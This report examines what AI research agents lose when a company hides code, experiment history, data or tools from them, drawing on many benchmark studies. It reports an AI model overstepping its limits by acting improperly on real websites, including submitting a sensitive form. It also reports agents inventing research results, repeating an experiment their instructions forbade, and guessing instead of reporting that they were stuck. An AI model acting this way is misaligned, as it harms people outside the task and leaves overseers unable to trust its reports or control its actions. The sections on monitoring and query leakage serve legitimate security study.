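In this comparison, the prompt's length changed, but the models also could no longer run code and correct their mistakes, and they had to write a patch in an exact format. Many of the failed patches had wrong line numbers or referred to files that didn't exist. Without a test of a short prompt under the same conditions, it's impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the length. In *RECUBE*, Hong and colleagues compared a full prompt with step-by-step exploration and found differences of only about two points.

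The short successful runs are also weak evidence that reading less helps, because easy bugs take less reading and agents solve them more often. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) accounted for this by comparing runs on the same task, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Longer runs were more likely to fail overall, but more likely to succeed when compared with other runs on the same task. Agents that gathered more context before editing also succeeded more often. A company that limited its agents' reading because successful runs tend to be short would probably lower their success rate.

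### Code that agents open but don't use

Experts can also judge how much code agents need. For *ContextBench* (2026), experienced developers marked the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 issues, an average of about 460 lines in four files. The benchmark then compared this with the code that agents retrieved. The table gives the results for four models on a subset of 500 issues.

| Model | Share of necessary lines retrieved | Share of retrieved lines that were necessary | Gap between code opened and code used | Issues solved |
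|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 30% | 18% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 20% | 53% |
| Devstral 2 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 53% | 43% | 36% |

About 50% to 70% of the lines agents retrieved were unnecessary. But the two models that retrieved the least unnecessary code also missed the most necessary code and solved the fewest issues. This may not be cause and effect, because there were only four models and they differ in many other ways, but it suggests that agents have good reason to read widely.

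Agents sometimes opened code that the experts had marked as necessary but then failed to use it, and *ContextBench* attributes some failures to this. Using that code better would have helped these agents, whereas hiding it would have made success less likely.

Code that is irrelevant to the fix can still be useful during the search. Suppose an agent investigating a loss spike reads the data loader, finds nothing wrong and moves on to the optimiser. The fix won't change the data loader, but reading it let the agent rule out one explanation. If the company had hidden the file, the agent might have blamed the data and stopped there.

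### Useful, useless and misleading context

Agents can fail to fix a bug even when they are told exactly which lines to change. *Beyond Localization* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three automatic repair systems on 300 bugs, telling each system which files and lines the developers had changed without revealing the fix. Success rose from 28% to 40% in one system, from 29% to 43% in another, and from 33% to 39% in the third. Each system still failed on more than half of the bugs, which suggests that finding the right code was not the main difficulty.

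They then added more material to the prompts of two systems that already had the correct location. The table gives the share of bugs that each system solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Material added to the correct location | Agentless | ExpeRepair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 48.7% |
| Related code and issue details, found through links within the project | 60.7% | 57.7% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 51.0% | 46.0% |
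| Material of the same kind about a different bug in the project | 49.3% | 43.3% |

Related code added nine or ten points even though the systems already had the location of the change. Giving an agent only the file it has to edit would therefore leave out useful code. Filler had no effect on one system and lowered the other's score by a few points. Misleading material did more harm, and the harm was severe in one case, where Zhao and colleagues combined two kinds of it and Agentless solved only 21%.

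This is the best evidence here that a narrower view can help. A company's records contain abandoned designs, old versions of functions and code that other teams wrote for similar purposes, any of which could mislead an agent. A long list of tools it doesn't need could also mislead it. A compartment that happened to hide this material might improve the agent's work. But a company would draw its compartments around the material it most wants to protect, which usually doesn't include abandoned designs.

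### Why a few files are often enough

*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the files that agents opened while fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks from public Python projects. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88%. If research at an AI company were like this, a small compartment would be enough for most tasks.

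There are two reasons to doubt that it is. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that more than 80% of the tasks in this benchmark require changes to only one file. They also cite work in which models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time without seeing how the project was organised, perhaps because they had memorised it during training.

In its main experiment, *RepoMirage* made the same tasks less local without changing how the programs behaved. It routed imports through chains of four extra files, moved fixed values into separate data files, and renamed the file that needed fixing while placing similar decoys nearby. Across eight models, average success fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, falling from 75.2% to 63.2%.

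Since agents could still read everything, the fall measures how hard it is to use scattered information. It also shows that how much code a task requires depends heavily on how the code is arranged. Fixing the same bug might involve one file in a tidy codebase and a dozen in a tangled one. A company that reorganised its code so that most changes stayed within one compartment could probably keep code secret with less harm to its agents' work, although the reorganisation would be expensive.

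A short summary of how the files fitted together recovered much of the loss on a harder set of tasks built from the same altered projects. It raised GPT-5's success rate at restoring a missing link in a chain of imports from 11% to 82%. The summary described the exact changes the researchers had made, so an ordinary overview would probably help much less. The agent also needed permission to open the files the summary described.

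Other changes affect several projects, however well each one is organised. *WideSWE* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required coordinated changes in several repositories. GPT-5.6-sol fixed at least one repository in 83% of tasks but completed only 42.5%. Some agents failed to recognise that another repository needed a change, even after inspecting it. If each team at a company ran only the tests inside its own compartment, every team's tests could pass while the change as a whole failed, and the company would not notice the harm caused by the narrower view.

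### Relevance filters and secrecy filters

A relevance filter gives the agent less to read by removing what the task doesn't need, while a secrecy filter does so by removing what the company considers sensitive, which the task may need. Evidence that one is harmless is therefore only weak evidence that the other is.

A good relevance filter can narrow what an agent sees with little loss. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds one into the agent's own model. When the agent opens a file or runs a command, the model reads the complete output and chooses its next action. A small added network then uses the model's internal activity to score each line, and the system drops the low-scoring lines from the record the agent carries forward. This saved up to 39% of tokens with little change in answer quality. One model, MiMo-V2-Flash, also fixed 3.8% more bugs.

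Relevance is hard to judge, though, and cruder filters can hurt performance. In tests of an earlier version, *SWE-Pruner* (2026), an agent solved 62% of tasks with no filter and 64% with SWE-Pruner, while using 31% fewer tokens. Two simpler methods reduced success to 54% and 50%. All of these filters were designed to keep what the agent needed, which is not the purpose of a secrecy filter.

SWE-Pruner Pro also limits the harm from mistakes in ways that a secrecy filter can't. The agent sees the full text once before the filter removes anything, and it can reopen the file if it later needs a line that was dropped. Wang and colleagues also trained the filter to keep lines of uncertain value, whereas a cautious security team would hide any file it was unsure about.

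An agent cannot undo a secrecy filter. It can ask for access, but only if it realises that something is missing, and a strict compartment may hide even the names of the files in it. Mohammadi and colleagues found that many agents guess instead of reporting that they are stuck.

The two filters also tend to give different results for the most important files. Algorithmic insights are among a company's most sensitive secrets, and much of a research agent's job is finding new ones, so the files a rival would most like to steal are often the ones a research task depends on. A need-to-know rule solves this when the secrets belong to the agent's own team, but not when the task depends on another team's work.

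Suppose the agent that has to measure warm-up in tokens instead of steps is working in a repository of 40 files and needs six of them. The company can apply either filter, and each hides ten files.

| File the task needs | With the relevance filter | With the secrecy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Function that sets the learning rate | Visible | Visible |
| Test for that function | Visible | Visible |
| Program for small experiments | Visible | Visible |
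| Program that restarts a run from a checkpoint | Hidden by mistake | Visible |
| Program for the company's largest run | Visible | Hidden |
| Settings for the company's largest run | Visible | Hidden |

The relevance filter hides nine irrelevant files, such as scripts for drawing charts, but it also hides one the agent needs, the program that reads checkpoints. After changing the function, the agent notices that checkpoints store warm-up progress in steps, so it searches for that program, opens it and corrects it. The filter's mistake delays the agent by a few minutes.

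The secrecy filter hides the ten files that would be most useful to a rival, including the program and settings for the largest run. The agent changes everything it can see, and all the visible tests pass. But the hidden settings still give the warm-up in steps, so the company's next large run may become unstable. The agent could not have prevented this without permission to read those settings.

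The number of visible files is the same in both cases, so it's a poor measure of what the agent loses. If the company hid ten of the 40 files at random, all six necessary files would remain visible only about 15% of the time. A relevance filter does much better than random hiding because it is designed to keep those files. A secrecy filter can do worse than random hiding if the necessary files are also the sensitive ones.

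The same secrecy filter would not hinder an agent asked to repair a chart of the loss, since that task needs none of the ten hidden files. How much the filter hinders a company's agents therefore depends on how often their tasks require the files the company wants to hide. None of these experiments measures how often that happens, and it probably varies a lot between teams.

A company could use records it already has to estimate how much agents would lose by working inside a proposed compartment. It would take successful runs by agents with full access and count those in which the agent read anything the compartment would hide, including search results and the output of hidden programs. The other runs would probably have gone the same way inside the compartment. If agents read hidden material in 10% of successful runs, the compartment would put roughly 10% of solved tasks at risk. The actual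 loss should be smaller, because agents open many files they don't need.

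## What do research agents lose without past experiments, data and shared results?

A repository shows the design that a team kept, but usually not the designs it tried and dropped. The experiment history records those designs and why the team dropped them. A company could let an agent read all the code it needs while hiding this history, the raw data or other teams' results. Researchers have tested some of these restrictions, mostly on small problems, and have usually found a smaller loss than from hiding code that a task requires. The loss was smaller partly because the experiments took minutes, so an agent that lacked a result could run the experiment again.

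### How an experiment loop uses history

Suppose an agent is trying to lower the final loss of a small language model. It edits the training script to try a change, such as a longer warm-up, then runs the script and compares the loss with the lowest from earlier runs. If the loss is lower, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old script, records the result and tries something else. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a version of this loop in which the agent decides at each step whether to propose a new approach, refine its best solution so far or debug it.

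Records of failed experiments can easily be lost. The case study *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that saved one change to the repository for each idea that worked. It undid the changes that failed, so they were recorded only in a research log, which the agent had to read in full at the start of every session. An agent with access to the repository but not the log would see only the successes.

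Without records of past experiments, agents may repeat ones that have already failed. They may also choose their next experiment badly, because a failure is often evidence about whether similar ideas will work. And they won't apply lessons from one project to the next.

Research agents that can't see one another's results are likely to repeat experiments. Suppose there are 100 plausible ideas for improving a training method, and three teams each try 30 of them at random. Without shared results, their 90 experiments will cover about 66 different ideas, since 100 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 66, and the other 24 will be repeats. With a shared list, they could cover 90. Agents built on the same model probably favour the same ideas, which would mean even more repeats. The system in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) avoids some repeats by having agents read a shared leaderboard, experiment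 logs and summaries of the last ten failures, while a scheduler removes duplicate proposals.

Written records don't prevent all repeats, though. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that an agent tested training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, even though its instructions said this had failed and told it not to try again. Each time, it reasoned that the circumstances had changed. Since agents with full access also waste experiments, only the additional waste counts as a loss when a company hides the history.

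### Removing an agent's own earlier attempts

*AlphaEvolve*, a 2025 report on a Google system that writes and improves programs, describes tests of two restrictions on the system. Normally, the system stores the programs it generates and shows some of them to the model to improve on. In one test, the developers gave the model the same initial program every time. In the other, they left out the extra context about the problem that they normally put in the prompt. Each restriction made the results noticeably worse on two mathematical problems, finding faster ways to multiply matrices and finding how many spheres can touch a central one. The report shows these results only as curves averaged over three runs, so the loss is hard to quantify.

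*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how an agent's results change with the records it can use. The agent made 30 attempts at each of nine problems, such as packing circles into a square and planning delivery routes. After each attempt it rewrote a short set of notes, and it could look up the code and results of any earlier attempt in a complete log. The table shows how the agent scored when its access to these records was changed, relative to the best result that any version achieved on the same problem.

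| What the agent could use | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and the log | 99.8% | $0.14 |
| The log without lasting notes | 97.9% | $0.14 |
| The whole history in every prompt | 94.9% | $0.32 |
| Notes and the best attempt so far | 94.1% | $0.15 |
| Notes without the log | 90.6% | $0.15 |
| No history | 87.3% | $0.12 |

An agent with no history lost about an eighth of its score. An agent that kept its notes but not the log did only slightly better, even though it could still see its latest attempt. Without the log, the agent lost about a third of its score on each of two problems, a geometry problem and the delivery-route problem, which together account for roughly four-fifths of the average loss across all nine. If research at a company is similar, hiding old experiments might make little difference to most projects but badly damage a few.

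The geometry problem also shows how agents use old records. Early in one run, a promising design crashed because the code supplied nine limits for ten parameters. The agent recorded the cause, fixed it in the next attempt and set a new best score. An agent that saw only a list of failed ideas might have abandoned the design. Much later, after 43 attempts had failed to beat attempt 33, the agent looked up that attempt's exact code, kept its main routine and added two new ideas. This set another new best score, by a small margin.

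A record of past attempts seems to become more useful as a run gets longer. Tam and colleagues tested agents on machine-learning competitions and on writing fast programs for graphics chips. One version of the agent saw only its most recent attempts, about six on average. Another saw a short digest of each attempt, about 42 on average, and could open the full record of any attempt. In the first tenth of a run, the two versions set new best scores equally often. After that, 12.0% of attempts set a new best with the digests and 10.2% did without them. Final results were 8.6% better on average with the digests.

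A third version merged all older attempts into one running summary and gained only 0.3%. In both this experiment and *LabBook*, a short summary was a poor substitute for looking up individual attempts. This is a problem for a company that hopes to replace hidden records with summaries, though someone who knew what the next project needed could presumably write better ones.

It is unclear whether stronger models need less history. On the competitions, the digests improved the weakest model's score by 7.9% and the score of GPT-6 Sol, the strongest, by 1.6%. But GPT-6 Sol was already close to the gold-medal standard, so it had little room to improve. On the chip programs, where scores were not limited in this way, it gained 8.3%, compared with 10.3% for the weakest model.

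These ablations restrict an agent more than most compartments would, because a company would normally let an agent read its own earlier attempts. They are a better guide to what happens when an agent takes over somebody else's project and can't see the old logs.

### Removing results from other projects

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, compared agents that could read their own earlier papers with agents that could not. The agents' task was to find better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve mathematics problems. Agents with access to their earlier work wrote 40 papers in sequence and read five of the previous ones before each new project. The model's accuracy on a 500-question test rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. Agents that could read only outside research achieved less than half of that gain. Accuracy levelled off at about 73.4% to 73.8%, with little improvement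 after the first ten papers.

The experiment also tested sharing between teams. Three teams that could read one another's papers averaged 78.7%, and the best reached 79.8%. Three further runs by teams that could read only their own papers averaged 77.4%. On these figures, reading your own team's earlier work adds about four points, and reading other teams' work adds about 1.3 more. The gain from reading other teams' work is the more relevant figure for a company that restricts access by team.

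Sharing made more difference to speed. The three teams reached 76.2% after seven papers, while a single team needed 23. But the three teams cost about three times as much. They also sometimes duplicated experiments because they started on similar ideas before they could see one another's results.

The exact figures are not reliable, because there were few runs and choosing the best of 40 techniques on the same test inflates the final accuracy. Some papers also contained invented results, so people had to check the code and output behind the reported scores, and an archive of unchecked agent research could be worse than no archive. The techniques were mostly variations on known prompting methods, which is a narrow kind of research.

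Later experiments have tested whether lessons carry over between machine-learning tasks. In *Why Solve It Twice?*, Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026) ran an agent on 22 competitions. Without stored lessons, it won medals in nine. They then reran the 13 failures with lessons from other competitions, and the agent won medals in eight of them. This raised the medal rate from 40.9% to 77.3%, but some of the reruns might have succeeded without the lessons, since the agent got a second chance only where it had failed.

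A smaller test in the same paper is better controlled. On eight competitions, the agent won five medals with no lessons and five when it received all 159 stored lessons at once. When it received only the lessons for its type of task, it won eight. So the lessons helped only when they were sorted by task type. One useful lesson, which the agent learned while classifying pictures of cats and dogs, was that adding a weak model to a strong one can make the combined predictions worse. The agent avoided that mistake in two later competitions.

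Memory from some scientific programming tasks can also help agents substantially with others. In *MUSE* (2026), agents wrote correct programs for 44.3% of 140 tasks without memory and for 62.1% with memory from a different benchmark. The rate was only slightly higher, at 66.4%, with memory from the same benchmark.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) finds that when coding agents reuse lessons from earlier tasks, they benefit mainly from general guidance about how to work, such as a convenient way to test a fix, rather than from knowledge of a particular subject. If this also holds for AI research, a company could share a lot of useful experience without revealing its secret algorithmic insights. Sharing only general guidance would not help when another team needs the insight itself.

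### Faster work, but often the same result

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping experience from earlier research tasks had a big effect on agents' speed but very little effect on the final quality of their work. The study tested five agents on sequences of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. In one condition, the agent kept its files, code and conversation from earlier tasks, and in the other it started afresh each time.

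After a quarter of the time, the agents with history led those without it by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because they produced a first working solution sooner, by as much as nine minutes for one agent. By the end, the gap was 1.2 points. History improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's final results by 7.6 points, while the other four agents' results changed by between −0.9 and +0.4.

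Qin and colleagues also varied the time limit between 15 and 60 minutes for one agent and one type of task. History improved the final result less when the limit was longer. An agent without history can catch up by running more experiments of its own if it has time.

At an AI company, the loss therefore depends mainly on how many experiments an agent can run. An agent tuning a small model might run hundreds in a day, so losing the history would delay it by a few hours. An experiment on a large training run may take weeks and occupy thousands of chips. An agent that can't see the result can't recover it without a lot of time or compute. The published tests probably understate the loss for large training runs, because all of their experiments took little enough time and compute to repeat.

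### When earlier experience misleads

Agents also need to choose the right records. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE Context Bench* with pairs of related software issues. They recorded an agent's work on one issue, then asked an agent to resolve the other. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 issues.

| Earlier work available to the agent | Issues solved |
|---|---|
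| None | 26.3% |
| Full record of the related issue | 27.3% |
| Short summary of the related issue | 34.3% |
| All full records, for the agent to choose from | 26.3% |
| All short summaries, for the agent to choose from | 22.2% |

The right summary helped the agent solve eight more issues. When it had to find that summary among the others, it solved four fewer than with no help, although that difference could easily be chance. The agent chose a matching summary for only 36% of issues, and a matching full record for 18%. A wrong summary can suggest a plausible cause that is unrelated to the new issue.

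In tests on the full set of 376 issues, four other agents also improved when they received the right summary. Their gains ranged from about one to five points, and Claude's was just under four. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the same code change had fixed both issues in at least 113 of the pairs, so a summary of the earlier work could nearly give away the answer. But Zhu and colleagues didn't remove failed or low-quality attempts from the records, and a company that checked its records could do better.

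Purpose-built search tools recovered part of the benefit. With the best one, Claude solved 30.3% of the 99 issues and worked faster than with no memory. So the low score for free choice mainly reflects poor searching, which companies can improve. As they do, an open archive will become more useful to them, and they will lose more by closing it.

Even relevant experience can mislead an agent by making it too confident. Qin and colleagues describe a case in which very specific notes from earlier tasks led Sonnet to stay with a weaker type of model. When they compared relevant notes with notes from unrelated tasks, the relevant notes gave three of the four agents a better first solution, but those three then took longer to find good solutions. Most agents' final results were much the same with either kind of notes.

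### What OpenAI's data agent needs to know

OpenAI has published one comparison from inside the company in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026), which describes an agent that answers employees' questions by querying the company's data. The company's data platform holds over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets and has more than 3,500 users, including research staff. Many of the tables look alike, so finding the right one can be among the slowest parts of an analysis.

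In the comparison, the agent was asked how many people used ChatGPT's image generator each day. It finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds with its memory of earlier work, but was still running after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without it. OpenAI chose this example to show off the feature, so the average speedup is probably much smaller than a factor of 16.

The agent stores corrections that would be hard to work out from the data. For example, to select the users in one product experiment, it had to match exact text from the experiment's settings. It can also search chat messages and company documents. When someone asked why use of one feature had fallen in December, the agent explained that a logging fault had started on 13 November. An agent with only the usage figures might have concluded that people had stopped using the feature.

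This agent already works under a form of need-to-know, since it can query only the tables that the employee asking the question has permission to see. When a table is off limits, the agent either says so or uses another dataset the employee can access. Reporting the problem is much safer than guessing, which many coding agents do when files are missing. Using another dataset is riskier because the company has so many similar tables, and one may include logged-out users while another may not. Xu and colleagues give no figures on how often the agent lacks access or how much this affects its answers.

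### Which tasks need the raw data?

An agent can often improve a system without reading the data that the system processes. *AlphaEvolve* describes how Google's system sped up an important step in training its Gemini models by an average of 23%. The system needed the sizes of the matrices multiplied in that step, but not the text on which Gemini trains. Google collected realistic sizes from users of the program that performs the step, tuned the program on half of them and tested it on the rest. Even these sizes can be sensitive, because they can reveal a model's dimensions.

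For some tasks, a separate program can read the records and give the agent only a score. Google used the same system to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A simulator tested each proposed rule on past records of jobs and machines. The winning rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. With a set-up like this, a company could keep the records from the agent, though the agent could still learn something about them from repeated scores.

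A small sample should be enough to write a program that reads a new file format or to check that a data loader works, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. If one document in 100,000 is corrupt, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Averages can also hide such a document. An agent investigating a loss spike therefore needs the batch that preceded it. Finding duplicates, wrong labels or test answers in the training data also requires the records themselves.

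There seems to be no ablation that hides raw data from research agents but leaves them statistics or a sample, so it is unclear how many tasks need the raw data and how many can be done without it. OpenAI's data agent queries tables directly when its stored descriptions are missing or out of date, which suggests that even with good descriptions, some questions can be answered only from the data.

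### Does isolation preserve variety?

Hiding past results could arguably improve research, because teams that can't see one another's work might explore more widely. If all agents read the same results, they may all pursue whichever idea is ahead, and nobody will discover that a neglected one was better.

Some evidence suggests that seeing past results can also make agents do worse. History led some of the agents Qin and colleagues tested to hold on to old assumptions, and Opus 5 achieved a better final result with history on only 34% of tasks. In *LabBook*, an agent that always saw its best earlier attempt did worse than one that chose which attempts to look up, perhaps because the first agent kept returning to the same design. Some search systems also keep groups of solutions apart so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

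However, these systems usually let the groups exchange solutions, whereas a compartment separates the groups and blocks that exchange. *CodeEvolve* (2025) found that the pattern of exchange between groups was one of the main factors in beating AlphaEvolve's published results. In another ablation, configurations that drew on two or three other solutions beat AlphaEvolve, while those that only developed a single line did not.

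The benefit of variety also depends on the problem. Tam and colleagues compared an agent that could consult its whole history with two systems that explored several branches and showed the model less of what had happened in other branches. In the competitions, where the main decision is which type of model to use, the branching systems started behind but finished within 3% of the other agent. They fell much further behind in writing chip programs, where improvements build on one another. After 100 attempts, the full-history agent's programs ran 2.99 times as fast as the standard version, compared with 1.85 and 1.41 times for the other two systems. The systems differed in other ways, so history may explain only part of the gap.

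Isolation is also an unreliable way to get variety. Agents that use the same model and instructions tend to have the same first ideas, and the three teams in *AgentRxiv* duplicated work when they hadn't yet seen one another's papers. In *LabBook*, independent attempts with no history did worst. A company can get variety more directly by using different models or instructions. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, AlphaEvolve automatically varies its instructions to stop the model from repeating patterns.

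Agents can also share facts without sharing every idea. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) distinguishes between facts that hold for a whole problem and lessons that apply to only one approach. If a dataset contains duplicates, every agent benefits from knowing that, and rediscovering it in each branch wastes computing time. Knowing which approach is currently winning is more likely to make agents converge on it.

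A company with open records can withhold them from a few agents until those agents have developed their own ideas, then show them everyone else's results. Compartments take away that choice. They also separate agents according to which information is sensitive, and there is little reason to expect those divisions to fall where fresh ideas are most useful.

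## What does taking away tools cost?

An agent that loses its tools can still read the files and past results it is given, but it can find out less for itself. How much it loses depends heavily on the tool. Without the ability to run code, an agent loses its main way of checking its own work. Secrecy rarely requires this restriction, because code can run on a machine with no outside connection. Web searches and outside AI services send information out of the company, so a security team has much more reason to limit them.

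The RAND framework follows this pattern. None of its five levels stops people from running code, and most of its limits on tools restrict connections. The table shows how the main limits that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list would probably affect an agent.

| Level | Rule | Likely effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISL3 | Staff handle insights separately from general browsing and can open only approved outside sites | It can read a library's official documentation but can't search the whole web |
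| ISL3 | Unknown outside code goes into a separate environment, and library versions stay fixed until someone reviews an update | It can't install a new package as soon as it needs one |
| ISL3 | Administrative access needs a stated reason and soon expires | It has to ask before changing shared systems, perhaps more than once |
| ISL4 | Production systems that run highly sensitive workloads have no connection to the internet | It has no live web access there |
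| ISL4 | Highly sensitive compartments share few or no databases and services | It can't query one company-wide database |
| ISL4 | Developers working with sensitive insights can't use AI coding assistants that send material to outside vendors | It has to run on a model the company hosts itself |

### Running code

A coding agent usually edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. A research agent also runs small experiments. An agent that can't run code has to predict what its code will do. If it misspells the name of a setting, it may not find out until a large training job has waited hours for chips and then crashed.

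The bug-fixing experiments by Raju and colleagues give a rough idea of the loss. Models did far worse when they had to write a fix in one attempt without running anything, though longer prompts may explain part of the drop. Many of the failed fixes named files that didn't exist, which an agent could have discovered by trying to apply the fix.

A company can replace direct execution with a service that runs the agent's code elsewhere and returns a result. The service reveals less if it returns only "pass" or "fail", but the agent then learns less from each run. Suppose one line of a 1,000-line program is faulty and the agent can test any group of lines separately. It needs about ten runs to find the line by halving the group each time, since 2^10 = 1,024. An error message might identify the line in one run.

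One measure in RAND's ISL3 could let an agent run code without being able to read it. The company's build system assembles sensitive components only when a job runs, then removes the assembled version or restricts access to it. An agent could then train a model with another team's optimiser without reading the optimiser's code. It would see whether the loss improved, but if the job crashed inside the optimiser, it would probably need the other team's help. The company would also have to control what the job can print, because a program can print the contents of files it opens.

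### Searching inside the company

Agents can spend much of their effort looking things up. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that share a record of their trials while trying to improve a language model's training program. In one run, the agents directed 57.9% of their parseable shell commands at this record. This figure measures how often they consulted the record, but not how much doing so helped.

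The researchers counted these commands while designing an ablation that would hide past trials. Agents mostly read the record of those trials with ordinary text commands, so the researchers blocked those commands as well as the special tools for reading it. They kept a tool that copies the best program so far into the agent's working folder, which lets an agent build on the best result without seeing the ideas, scores and crash logs from earlier trials. A company could use the same arrangement between teams, unless it needs to keep the program itself secret.

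If a company switches off a search tool but leaves the files open, an agent can still list folders and search for keywords, but this can be a poor substitute. In tests by Hong and colleagues, agents did better with tools for finding a file's callers, even though they could already read every file. Security teams have reason to distrust company-wide search tools, because an attacker who reaches the search index can search text copied from many places. A separate index for each compartment would reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit for tasks that stay within one compartment.

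### What a web search reveals

Research agents use the web to read new papers, check the documentation of public software and look up error messages. An agent without web access relies on what its model learned in training. That includes much older research, so the agent loses most on recent work. It may also write code for an outdated version of a library without detecting the change.

Search queries can reveal secrets even when the agent never uploads a file. Suppose an agent searches for "loss spike after batch size increase", then for a problem with an unusual optimiser, then for the same problem in very large models. Each query looks harmless, but together they suggest that the company is training a very large model with that optimiser and increasing the batch size during the run. The search provider sees all three, and some providers, such as Google, also develop competing AI models.

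*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk with 1,001 chains of questions, most of which require both private company documents and public web pages. The answer to one question becomes part of the next. In one example, an agent searches the web twice for a retailer's growth in online traffic in 2020, although the answer, 15%, is in a private document. Its next query, on a different subject, contains the figure 15%. Someone who sees all three queries can guess how fast the retailer's traffic grew.

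The researchers measured leakage by giving another model only the agent's web queries, in order, and asking it to work out private facts about the company. The six open models they tested often leaked information. Telling the agents to protect privacy helped some models more than others. Training an agent only to answer correctly made leakage worse, perhaps because specific queries find better pages.

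They then trained a small model with rewards for correct answers and penalties for queries that leaked. Its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%, and the share of runs that leaked fell from 34.0% to 6.5%. This shows that a company can reduce leakage a lot without making the agent less accurate than it was before training. The rise in accuracy doesn't show that careful queries work better, because the training also gave the model practice at the task.

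A leak rate of 6.5% is still high for a valuable secret. If each run leaks independently, the chance of at least one leak in ten runs is about 49% (1 − 0.935^10 ≈ 0.49). Gurung and colleagues designed the questions to tempt agents into leaking, so ordinary tasks would probably leak less often. But a large company may run thousands of agents, and a single query about a new training technique could reveal the main idea.

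Gurung and colleagues found that in an earlier set of company research tasks, agents could do the web research and the private research separately. For tasks like these, a simpler solution could be to have an agent without access to secrets read the public literature and pass its findings to the agent inside the compartment. This works less well when the private results determine what to search for next.

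### An offline copy of the web

With an offline copy, an agent searches pages stored on the company's own servers, so no outside provider sees the queries. Gurung and colleagues used such a copy, a fixed collection called BrowseComp-Plus, to make training cheaper and ensure that agents searched the same documents the researchers had used to write the questions. Their 58.1% accuracy therefore comes from searches of stored pages.

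This shows that agents can do web research offline, but it probably overstates how well an offline copy would work at a company. The researchers wrote their questions from pages in the collection and checked that a reasonable agent could find those pages. A company can't know in advance which pages its agents will need. None of these tests also ran the same agent on the live web, so they don't measure how much accuracy agents lose by using an offline copy.

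AI companies are better placed than most to build a good copy of the web, because they already collect large amounts of web text to train their models. The copy would soon go out of date, but a company could add new pages in bulk. If it did this weekly, the copy would be three or four days old on average, which is recent enough for most questions about published research. Fetching individual pages when an agent asks for them would be more convenient, but each request would reveal something about the agent's work.

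Stored pages also can't respond to an agent's actions, which matters for some of AI companies' tests of their models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several cases in which Claude acted improperly on outside websites, including one in which it submitted a sensitive form on a real site. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also reports the decision.

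In one of the affected tests, Claude had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carry them out. Offline copies of the pages would be enough for tasks that involve only reading. For tasks such as filling in a form, Anthropic would need working imitations of the websites, which take time to build, and a model might behave differently on them than on the real web. Other evaluations, such as a set of mathematics problems, can run offline with no loss.

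Anthropic imposed this restriction to control its models, not to protect secrets, and it covers evaluations rather than the agents that do the company's research. The restriction is therefore weak evidence about how much research agents would lose. But it shows that a leading AI company can cut a whole category of work off from the live internet at short notice, even though Anthropic describes the cases' real-world impact as minimal.

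### Databases

An agent with access to a database can use the result of each query to decide what to query next. When investigating a loss spike, for example, it might compare the loss across data sources, find that one looks odd, and then break that source down by language and date.

A company could replace this access with prepared reports, but it would have to guess which comparisons the agent will need. If the records have ten fields, there are 45 ways to compare two fields and 120 ways to compare three. A person could run queries for the agent, but the agent would have to wait for an answer to each follow-up question. A more promising substitute is a program that answers the agent's queries with totals and averages and never shows individual records. The agent could use these to find the odd source, but not the corrupt document within it. The program would also have to block some combinations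 of queries, because subtracting one total from another can reveal a single record.

OpenAI's data agent works under a milder restriction, because it can open only certain tables but can still ask follow-up questions. ISL4's rule against shared databases would go further, because an agent would no longer have a single place to answer a question that involves two compartments, even with permission.

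### Computing clusters

Access to a computing cluster lets an agent start training runs, watch them and change their settings. Without it, the agent can still suggest experiments, but a person has to run them. If each experiment takes 20 minutes, an agent that starts its own jobs could run 72 a day, one after another. If a person has to start each job, takes half an hour to respond and works eight hours a day, about ten experiments get done a day.

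The agent could reduce the waiting by asking for many experiments at once. That works when the experiments are independent, such as trying 20 learning rates, but it works badly for debugging, where each result determines the next test. When Claude diagnosed the crashing jobs at Anthropic, it changed one setting at a time on the running jobs. If someone had needed to approve and start every test, they would have lost much of the time that Claude saved.

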